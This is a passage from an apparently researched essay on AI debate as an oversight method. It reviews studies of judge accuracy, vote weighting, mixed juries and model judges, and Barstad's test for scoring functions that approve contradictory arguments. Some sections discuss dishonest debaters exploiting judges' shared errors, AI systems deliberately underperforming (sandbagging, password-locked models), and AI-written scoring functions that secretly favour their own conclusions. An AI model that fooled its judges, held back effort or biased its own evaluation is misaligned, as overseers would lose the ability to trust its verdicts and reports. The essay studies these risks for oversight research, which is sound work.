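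In the transcripts that Khan and colleagues read, honest debaters often lost because they didn't quote a passage that disproved the opponent's claim, or because they repeated old quotations instead of finding new ones. A ban on new evidence would force even a skilled debater to do the same. Christiano's rule for silence, under which the judge gives no credit to a claim that nobody had time to answer, deals with last-minute surprises and still lets debaters introduce evidence earlier.

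### Length, turns and order

Word limits have better support than the ban on new evidence, at least when the judges are AI models. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which two models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated the six resulting debaters from their wins and losses, and longer arguments earned higher ratings. They then discarded any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, so that neither side could win by writing more.

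People seem less sensitive to length, though the evidence is thin. In one of the preparatory trials, human judges read debates with either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument. Across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, judges' accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the models and instructions also changed between trials. Of the judges who gave feedback, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge. In the detective study, the padded arguments had the largest estimated effect of the four styles, but Liu and colleagues had given them an extra supporting reason as well as extra words. A length limit applied equally to both sides would prevent most of that advantage.

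More rounds also give a judge more to read. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate as the debate went on. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports no significant difference between one round and three. Human judges may need more rounds. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong were ones they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

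Tight length limits can greatly narrow the range of questions a debate can settle. A short passage can settle a question about a story, but the long physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected would not fit into three 150-word speeches. The debaters would have to pick out the disputed part, which the more elaborate debate rules are meant to help them do.

Debaters can write at the same time, or they can take turns, which gives one of them the last word. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares the two arrangements and finds no significant difference in accuracy. The comparison isolates the effect of turn order well, but it covers only AI judges reading debates between models that hadn't been trained to exploit the last word.

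The detective study seems to show that speaking order has a large effect on human judges. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards the first speaker, and say they balanced the order to avoid confusing it with other causes. But they balanced it across only four stories, and each story kept the same order throughout. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. If the side accusing the real culprit happened to speak first in the easier stories, the results would look the same. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

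Experimenters can also swap the positions of the two answers. Khan and colleagues showed every debate to their AI judges in both orders, because the judges often favoured one position. Sometimes GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after a swap and was more than 98% confident both times. Human judges who had read a debate or consultancy showed little of this bias.

If a judge always picks whichever answer comes first, showing the debate both ways gives each answer one vote and a score of one half. The bias no longer favours either side, but the judge's votes don't help identify the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* recommends putting the answers in a random order, which has the same effect on average and needs half as many judgements. For a single important question, though, using both orders seems worth the extra judgement, because if the verdict reverses,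 the designer knows not to trust it. Neither method reduces reach, since neither excludes any arguments.

### Claims that no quotation can settle

Most of the encouraging results come from questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also covers mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. In these tasks, the judge has the same information as the debaters but is often a weaker model. The paper compares debate with having the judge answer alone.

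When debaters could quote a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. Results on the other written questions were mixed. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest did better alone. Gemini Pro 1.5, which judged debates between copies of itself, also did better alone. On questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

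Debate may have helped with the stories mainly because debaters passed on pieces of the text. This would fit with judges doing best of all when they could read the text themselves. But information can't be the whole explanation, because the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues passed on more text than debaters did and still left judges less accurate. Comparing types of question also changes two things at once, because without a hidden text the judge has nothing to learn from quotations and the debaters have no checked evidence to offer. As another explanation, the researchers suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers tune them to answer questions directly.

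For questions with no text to quote, designers could try to reduce the dispute to a simpler point that a weak judge can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a method of this kind with debate on 620 very hard exam questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. Under the other method, both models were told to look for the truth together. At each turn they identified the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and could either keep their answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge then read the transcript and answered the question.

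The table gives the percentage of right answers. "Separate advice" means that both models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| Pair of models | Stronger model's first answer | Debate | Separate advice | Search for the crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 |

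Debate did badly here, given that a judge who tossed a coin between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. The search for a crux did much better on average. A judge who always trusted the stronger model would have done slightly better than that, but the judge wouldn't normally know which model was stronger. The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With the first pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with the search for a crux, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

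These results say little about whether weak judges can settle a crux, because the judges hardly ever had to. Jiang and colleagues break the judge's accuracy down roughly as

The probability that the judge accepts the right answer is P(the models agree on the right answer) × P(the judge accepts an agreed answer) + P(the models still disagree) × P(the judge then picks the right one).

The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. The second part of the sum was therefore tiny, and the result depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the truth, which they often failed to do. GPT-4o gave up its current answer in about 86% of its moves, at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

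The design also has the models look for a crux, lets them change sides and gives them a shared goal, and any of these could account for the improvement. To isolate the effect of looking for a crux, experimenters would have to keep the models on opposite sides and require them to narrow the dispute. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. That is reasonable for studying how competent models settle disagreements, but a scoring function is supposed to work even when a system tries to deceive the judge, and if two such systems agreed on a falsehood, neither would challenge it.

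Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need their own kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. In the sorting case, a tool could run the program and certify the output, much as their tool certified quotations. Such tests would settle the dispute over the flawed version but not the sound one, since they can never cover every list. The opponent's failure to find a counterexample would be some evidence that the program is sound, if the judge had reason to think the opponent could find one if it existed. Otherwise the judge needs an argument about how the program works.

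Barstad means to deal with such arguments by using templates and by showing judges one step at a time. Ought, a research organisation, ran an experiment on step-by-step evaluation in 2020, but the later debate experiments described here all let judges read whole transcripts. The judges' errors give some reason to think that smaller steps would help. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and a judge assessing a single step has less to miss. Slower reading doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues released the speeches one at a time, with a minimum reading time for each, and their judges still did little better than chance.

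## Whether facts about a judge show which verdicts to count

Besides limiting the form of arguments, a designer can count some judges' verdicts more heavily than others'. Barstad would favour people who are hard to fool, and Irving and colleagues suggested giving extra weight to those who turn out to judge well. If the designer knew each judge's accuracy and the judges erred independently, the designer could use probability theory to calculate the best weights.

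### The best weights for independent judges

Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone judges it, and that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *p* in either case. If she accepts the claim, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*). If she rejects it, they go down by the same factor. The factors for independent judges multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The best rule therefore adds the weights of the judges who accept, subtracts the weights of those who reject, and accepts the claim if the total is above zero. Each judge's weight is

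w = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight because her verdict is evidence for the opposite answer.

Let the engineer be right 90% of the time and the student and the lawyer 60% each. A simple majority is right in three situations:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the engineer and just one of the others are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
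- the student and the lawyer are right and the engineer is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

These add up to 79.2%, so a majority vote does worse than asking the engineer alone. The formula gives her a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each. She outweighs the two of them together, so the weighted vote always matches her verdict and is right 90% of the time. The other verdicts still help the designer decide how sure to be. If all three accept a claim, the odds are about 20 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 95%. If the engineer accepts it and the others reject it, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

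The earlier illustration gave the engineer a weight of 3 and the others 1, which would lead to the same decisions. The exact ratio matters only in larger groups. Under the formula, it takes six opposing judges, each 60% accurate, to outvote the engineer.

A designer has to estimate *p* from test questions. A judge who gets ten out of ten would get an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. One common correction adds an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong one, which lowers the estimate to 11/12 and the weight to 2.4. A short test can distinguish the engineer from the student, but small differences take far more questions to detect. A designer would need to ask each judge about 750 questions to distinguish one who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

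### When judges share their mistakes

Suppose six more judges join the engineer, each right 60% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, they outvote her only when all six disagree with her, and the group is right 90.1% of the time, which is almost no improvement. But if the six took the same course, picked up the same misconceptions and always give the same verdict, they outvote her every time they disagree with her, and the group's accuracy drops to 60%. Testing the judges individually would produce the same weights in both cases, because each of the six is still right 60% of the time.

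Adding judges doesn't solve this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that Condorcet's jury theorem implies majority votes can turn weakly good judgment into strong judgment, but can also make weakly bad judgment worse. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

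Real judges are probably good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose that a fifth of the questions contain a trap, and that each judge has a 20% chance of getting those right and a 70% chance on the rest. Average accuracy is still 60%. But a majority of 101 judges is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the traps, so it is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more judges won't raise that figure. The size of the majority is also misleading, because about 80% of the judges agree on the wrong answer to a trap, while only about 70% agree on the right answer to an ordinary question.

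Designers could record which judges err on the same questions and adjust the weights accordingly. Three judges can produce only eight patterns of right and wrong verdicts on a question, but twenty can produce more than a million, so designers would have to simplify. Irving's ε rule instead limits the number of errors, regardless of which judges make them. In the detective study, altered speeches moved verdicts towards the side that used them, which suggests that some errors are common to many people.

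### Telling ability from leaning

A single accuracy figure also hides the kind of mistake a judge makes. One judge may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, while another can tell them apart fairly well but says yes too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of true claims that a judge accepts and *F* the share of false claims that she accepts. Then

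ability: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

leaning: c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting. (These simple formulas assume that true and false claims produce impressions that vary by the same amount, which may not hold.)

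Suppose that a test with equal numbers of true and false claims gives these results:

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Lawyer | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

Both are right 65% of the time, but the student is better at telling true claims from false ones. If she became just strict enough to stop leaning toward acceptance, she would be right about 70% of the time. A designer can also leave her as she is and weight her acceptances and rejections differently. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, while her rejection divides them by 0.40/0.10, or 4. Her rejections should therefore get more than three times the weight of her acceptances on the logarithmic scale.

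Leaning also affects how well a test result carries over to real use. If nine out of ten claims were false and both judges behaved as before, the student would be right only 45% of the time, because she accepts so many false claims, while the lawyer would still be right 65% of the time. A designer who had tested them on equal numbers of true and false claims, and recorded only their accuracy, could not have predicted this from the results.

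### Confidence as a weight

Carro and colleagues tested weighted voting on people, using each judge's own confidence instead of measured accuracy. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, with ten narrower points in each. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that scientists have or have not captured an image of a black hole. They then chose between two statements about a narrower point and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

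Roughly half the people in each condition started with the right general belief. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and answered again. After the debate, some people instead answered a question on a different point within the same topic, which tested whether the debate's effect would transfer. Others discussed the debate afterwards with other people or with two AI models.

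To study voting, the researchers later sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had never voted together.

| Condition | Sample | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a different point | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 |
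| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | same 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The improvements for debate and for both kinds of voting are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons). Consultancy made no significant difference. The debate group started at 41%, ten points lower than the consultancy group, and guessing between the two possible answers would have raised its score to about 50%. Its final score, 53 right out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing. But the changes of mind suggest that debate helped. Of the 38 people who started with the right answer, only 4 gave it up, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it. People guessing afresh would have abandoned right answers much more often.

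The transfer result is weaker. People's accuracy on a point other than the one debated was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit transfers, because people scored about the same on both points. With groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 15 percentage points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit transfers.

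The weighted vote had the highest accuracy, but the weights added very little. It was right in 47 of the 72 groups, and a plain majority was right in 45. The weighted vote also led by two groups before the debate, and both methods were right in 14 more groups afterwards. These results support reading a debate and perhaps voting afterwards, but they give almost no evidence for weighting votes by confidence.

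The form of the weights may be partly responsible. The researchers used the reported ratings as weights without recalibrating them. Suppose one judge reports 95 and the two who disagree with her report 50 each. Their combined weight of 100 exceeds hers, so they win. If the ratings were probabilities of being right, the logarithmic formula would give the other two judges no weight, and she would win. But a rating of 50 on a scale that starts at "not at all confident" isn't a probability, so a designer would first have to find out how often judges who report 50 are right.

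Confidence did predict accuracy to some extent. Among people who had read debates, including those who went on to a discussion, 61% gave the right answer. This rose to 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75% among those with at least 85. Ignoring everyone below 85, much as Barstad suggests ignoring unsure judges, would leave only 28% of the verdicts.

Confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. These people ended up more confident than those who had read a debate, and were right less often. Discussion among people raised their confidence from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A weight based on confidence would therefore favour people who had just talked to each other over people who had not, even though talking had not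 made them more accurate.

### What judges already believe

In these results, a judge's prior belief seems to be a much better guide than confidence to which verdicts are right. When at least two of the three members of a group had the right general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 83% of the time. In the other groups, it was right 42% of the time. That gap of more than 40 points is much larger than the difference the weights made, and it shows how much less accurate a majority vote can be when judges share an error.

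A designer can't easily use it, however. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements so that the right general belief favours the right specific answer. They could sort people by belief because they knew which was right. On a question with no known answer, giving more weight to people with the "right" belief means deciding the answer beforehand.

A judge's beliefs also predict accuracy less well when the question follows less directly from them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views from an initial pool of 650. These participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks has no obvious advantage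 in judging that claim. Before any help from AI systems, the mainstream judges in the debate sessions were right about 64% of the time and the sceptical judges 62%.

The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had access to relevant sources. The judges could ask questions in each of three rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

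| Judges | Debate: before → after (%) | Consultancy: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy overall and among mainstream judges. Among sceptical judges, its advantage of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). After a debate, the two groups were about equally accurate, so there would have been little reason to give one more weight than the other.

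In consultancy, the sceptical judges did better, and the session counts show why. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 86% of sessions and sceptical judges in 82%. When it was wrong, mainstream judges still agreed with it in 71% of sessions and sceptical judges in only 53%. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 for the mainstream judges and 0.8 for the sceptical ones, and both groups leaned towards agreeing. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about a pandemic also distrust a confident chatbot. Whatever the reason, a designer who gave mainstream judges more weight because their views fit the science better would have favoured the less reliable group. (Each person judged several claims, so the counts represent fewer independent observations than they appear to.)

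Rahman and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about relying on judges' confidence. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80%. Their initial confidence didn't reliably predict their accuracy either. After a debate, judges with low initial confidence were right 77% of the time, those with moderate confidence 67%, and those with high confidence 71%.

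### Mixed juries

If designers can't tell which belief is right, they might still avoid choosing judges who all hold the same one. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. A large jury whose members share a bias would repeat the same error.

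Diversity among judges could make it harder for a debater to win with tricks. If nine judges all fall for impressive jargon, a debater can win all nine votes with it. If three fall for jargon, three for emotional stories and three for length, each trick alone wins only three votes, and the other six judges can outvote them. But a long emotional story would still win six votes and the debate. Diversity also helps only if the judges who resist one trick can recognise the truth.

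Carro and colleagues have some evidence on diversity, but it comes from panels of AI models. They told some models to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one, had them judge a debate, and then let them discuss it. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed panels, the judges came from five models, and each also had a made-up demographic profile. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven (p = 0.006). In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of three showed a similar but non-significant pattern.

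In panels of three identical models, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in, and the panels became less accurate. Minority judges with the right general belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. In mixed panels this pattern reversed, but the reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven.

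These results are a reason to collect verdicts before judges talk to each other, which the weighted-voting formula requires anyway. They don't show which kind of diversity matters, because the mixed panels varied both the models and the profiles, and the researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels. Enlarging panels of identical judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if the judges shared their errors. Among people, discussion brought no benefit beyond the debate itself.

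The debaters in this study also argued for statements fixed in advance. Voudouris and colleagues think it is crucial to know how a jury copes with the worst claims a debater could find, and an average over chosen statements can't show that.

### Expertise and tested skill

Expertise seems a safer guide than belief, because designers can check qualifications without knowing the answer to the question. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report a small test of this without debate. They showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the answers were usually right, and could research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

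Self-reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages didn't significantly predict how much probability people gave to the right answers (p ≥ 0.26 for each). This is limited evidence against the value of expertise, because the analysis tested whether people with medical experience did better across all 48 questions, including the ones on law and Lojban. Even a large advantage in surgery could disappear in that average. A proper test would measure whether medical experience helps with medical questions.

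Participants overall were right about 74% of the time and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by always agreeing with it. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, although the increase was smaller than when the answers were right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as support. This is another shared error, and giving diligent judges more weight wouldn't remove it, because it appeared after people had done their research.

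Irving and Askell distinguish skill at judging debates from knowledge of the subject. They note that political experts may forecast events worse than non-experts, and they would like to find or train "superjudges" by testing people. Their model is the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate for a year or more.

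For debate, Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't, to see whether some people judge consistently well, whether practice helps, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. They also want ways to identify good judges without an answer key, such as comparing someone's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Experimenters would still need known answers to test such a filter, and would have to check that it doesn't introduce bias. Comparison with other judges seems especially risky, since it would reward people who make the same mistakes as most other judges.

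Nobody yet seems to have good evidence that superjudges exist. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate or consultancy, which can't reveal individual skill. The judges in the COVID-19 study completed about nine debates each, too few to tell someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right 80% of the time. Recchia and colleagues gave each person 48 questions, which is more useful. Individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 percentage points, about what luck alone would produce if everyone were equally skilled. That may be because so many people deferred to the same AI system. Debate might bring out larger differences, since a judge who hears two opposing cases can't defer to both.

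A test that counts only right answers can also make a misunderstanding look like poor judgment. In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. One clarifying question might have prevented the wrong verdict, and in a later debate Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

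### Whether a model can stand in for the judge

Barstad's scheme depends on predicted verdicts, and some evidence from ratings of arguments is encouraging. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 AI models rate 631 speeches on 76 controversial topics. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and the better models ranked the speeches much as people did.

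But the stronger models gave systematically lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5 out of 5 on average, almost two points less than people did, while it rated speeches by human experts about the same as people did. If a scoring function has a pass mark, a model that ranks arguments correctly but scores them too low will fail some that people would accept. Designers could correct the scale with a sample of human ratings, but a correction based on human speeches would be wrong for machine-written ones, which are what an oversight system would have to score.

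The task was also to rate the quality of speeches, most of them on questions with no agreed answer. The result shows that models can predict what people on average find well argued. Barstad needs to know whether a particular person will accept a particular false step, and averaging 15 people's ratings hides the individual differences that his weights depend on.

An AI judge can be accurate without predicting human verdicts well. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges profiles that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without profiles. The researchers see this as promising for supervising AI systems. But if the people and the AI judges with profiles judged the same questions, the gap in accuracy means their verdicts differed on at least 8% of them.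 In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people instead outperformed AI judges in every set-up.

Carro and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because people and AI models judged debates from the same collection. Debate had mixed effects on the models, which started with far more knowledge than the people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% when relying on its own beliefs to 90.4% with debate (p = 0.044), Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

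To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers told them to hold the wrong general belief. People who really held it went from 20% correct before the debate to 44% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, as the people did, but only from 4% to 20%, so it still ended far below them. The human improvement comes from only 45 people and isn't significant by itself after correction. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they told the models both to respond from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

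A designer who had used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of mistaken people would have concluded that debate doesn't help them. A model trained on many verdicts from real people might do much better than one that is only told what to believe.

### Questions nobody can check

A judge's record of right and wrong verdicts on questions with known answers measures the quantity used in the weighting formula. The judge's beliefs, expertise and confidence are substitutes for that record, and a designer has to compare them with it before relying on them. In the experiments so far, confidence has predicted correct verdicts modestly within a single set-up and poorly across set-ups. Belief has predicted them strongly only where researchers already knew which belief was right.

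Even a measured record helps with unanswered questions only if the skill behind it carries over to them. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between subjects where expertise doesn't, but they present this as something to test. Designers could choose judges by their record in mathematics and see whether those judges also do well on law or medicine. Good results across several checkable subjects would make it more plausible that the judges are reliable elsewhere. But the unanswered questions might still be hard because they invite mistakes that these judges don't notice.

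Forecasting is a better test than most because nobody can check the answer when the judge gives a verdict, but everyone can check it later. Experimenters could set judges' weights from an earlier test, ask them to judge debates about events a year ahead, and then see whether the weighted vote does better than a simple majority. Some questions in AI research, such as whether a proposed experiment will succeed, could be used in the same way. Such tests wouldn't cover claims whose truth never becomes clear, such as that a system has no hidden goals, and a wrong verdict on such a claim might be discovered only after someone had relied on it.

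## Whether failure to argue both sides shows that a conclusion is true

Barstad has a test that a designer can run without knowing the right answers. The designer asks the same system for the best argument it can find for a claim, and then for the best argument for the claim's denial. If both arguments score high, the scoring function has approved an argument for a falsehood, because the claim and its denial can't both be true. Barstad would say that the function has wiggle room, meaning that it allows high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions. He wants functions to fail visibly in this way before anyone relies on them. The test is meant for arguments that claim to settle a matter, not for the drafts that Steiner has in mind.

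*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* introduces the test before most of the restrictions on argument steps, and acknowledges that it may at first show that mathematicians can be convinced of pretty much anything. The designer would then add restrictions one at a time and see whether contradictions become harder to reach. One possible measure is the number of steps a system needs to reach a contradiction. If it needs 40 steps when any agreement counts and 4,000 when only confident agreement counts, the confidence rule has helped, but a system that can write 10,000 steps can still reach a contradiction.

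In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose that judges have approved both "the program is safe" and "the program is not safe". The first implies that either the program is safe or the earth is flat. The second rules out the first option, so it follows that the earth is flat. If the permitted templates include these two inferences, a system that can prove one contradiction can prove any statement.

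### Four results for one program

Take the claim that the flawed sorting program, which always stops after ten sweeps, sorts every list. The test has four possible results:

| Best argument for the claim | Best argument for the denial | What the designer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | The scoring function has wiggle room |
| Low score | High score | The program is flawed (correct) |
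| High score | Low score | The program is sound (wrong) |
| Low score | Low score | Nothing, because the question is out of reach |

In the earlier illustration, an argument that used "list" in two senses could score 0.914 in favour of this program. Suppose an argument against the program, which works through the list of twelve numbers with the smallest at the end, scores 0.95. Both scores are high, so the designer knows that the rules are flawed. Comparing the two arguments would show that the first uses "list" for rows of at most eleven numbers. The designer then adds a question about reused terms, and the best remaining argument for the program scores 0.29, which moves the result to the second row. The test worked well here because it exposed a mistake that no judge had noticed in any single step.

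Suppose the designer had instead required every step to hold for all lists and had never added the question about reused terms. An argument about one particular list would break this rule and score zero, while the argument that uses "list" in two senses would still score 0.914 (third row). The designer would then see a high score for the claim and a low score for the denial, as with the sound program.

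The fourth row is a safer failure. A designer who admits only tests that cover every possible list will get this result for the sound program, but will at least know that the question is still open.

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, there are 850 where only the right answer has a high-scoring argument, 20 where only the wrong answer does, 30 where both do, and 100 where neither does. Without the test, a system could win approval for a false answer on 50 questions. The test lowers that to 20 by rejecting the 30 questions where both answers have high-scoring arguments, but the designer also loses the true answers to those 30. About 2.3% of the remaining 870 answers are wrong. The designer sees only that 870 questions had a one-sided result, and can't tell from the test that 20 of those results are wrong.

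### What a one-sided result can hide

The most obvious problem is that a scoring function may favour certain conclusions. A function that gives zero to every argument against the sorting program will never approve a contradiction about it. When a critic pointed out that a function can avoid rewarding contradictions without rewarding truth, Barstad agreed and called his condition necessary but not sufficient.

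A perfectly fair function can also give a one-sided result if the judges share a mistake. Suppose the engineer, the student and the lawyer all believe that a program that sorts short lists will sort long ones, and they think the list of twelve numbers is a trick. They would accept the argument for the flawed program and reject the one against it. Predicting their verdicts accurately wouldn't help, because the verdicts are wrong.

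The test should catch some mistakes that judges share. If judges favour cheerful claims, a system can word both sides cheerfully. "The program sorts every list" sounds like good news, and so does "our testers can find the fault today", so both might score high. Mistakes that depend on wording are fairly likely to produce such contradictions. False beliefs about the facts are harder to catch, because people can hold them consistently.

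Barstad would therefore also look for contradictions further away from the original claim. He suggests giving one system's argument network to another system and asking it to extend the network until it reaches a contradiction. The conclusions could include predictions that people can check easily, for example by running the flawed program on the list of twelve numbers. Barstad would also use the results of past experiments that the systems haven't seen.

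This makes the test much stronger for code and for much of science, because a false claim in those fields usually implies something that observation can show to be false. It helps much less with a claim such as "this system will never turn against its operators", because nobody wants to observe the events that would refute it.

The arguing system may also be able to write a strong argument for the denial but choose not to. Barstad told the same critic that he had thought a good deal about how to obtain systems that never hold back. He offered to explain his ideas on request but didn't do so in his reply. A system could also fall short without being dishonest. Barstad imagines searching for the systems that earn the most points, and notes that the search could get stuck before it finds one that tries hard on every request.

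*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, among its open problems. Researchers have studied sandbagging with password-locked models, which are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. To check Barstad's test the same way, experimenters could train a system to argue well for certain false claims only when it sees a password, and then test whether the search for wiggle room uncovers those arguments without the password. This would give some idea of how often the test misses a system that is holding back.

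Competition could also help. A second system could earn points for finding any high-scoring argument that the first one missed, though this fails if both have the same incentive to withhold it. Since no one can search every possible argument, Barstad would also let systems bet on what scores they could achieve. A system might claim a 99.97% chance that it could write an argument scoring at least 88.2%, and a rival could bet against it. Betting takes less work than writing out every argument, but someone still has to look for arguments often enough to penalize bad bets.

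### Limits on functions that AI systems propose

Barstad wants AI systems to help write scoring functions, which makes a biased function much more likely. An unconstrained system could use itself as the function, read every argument and give high scores only to those for conclusions it favors. If those conclusions were consistent with each other, the function would have no wiggle room.

Barstad's remedy is to let systems propose functions only within limits that people set. One limit is the length of the code, which can be too short to contain reasoning about a topic or a long list of favoured conclusions. The function can still call the model that predicts human verdicts, which is separate and doesn't count towards its length. People could also supply the parts from which systems must build the function. In the simplest version, people write the whole function and a system only fills in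 a few numbers, such as the pass mark or the weight given to judges who rarely contradict themselves.

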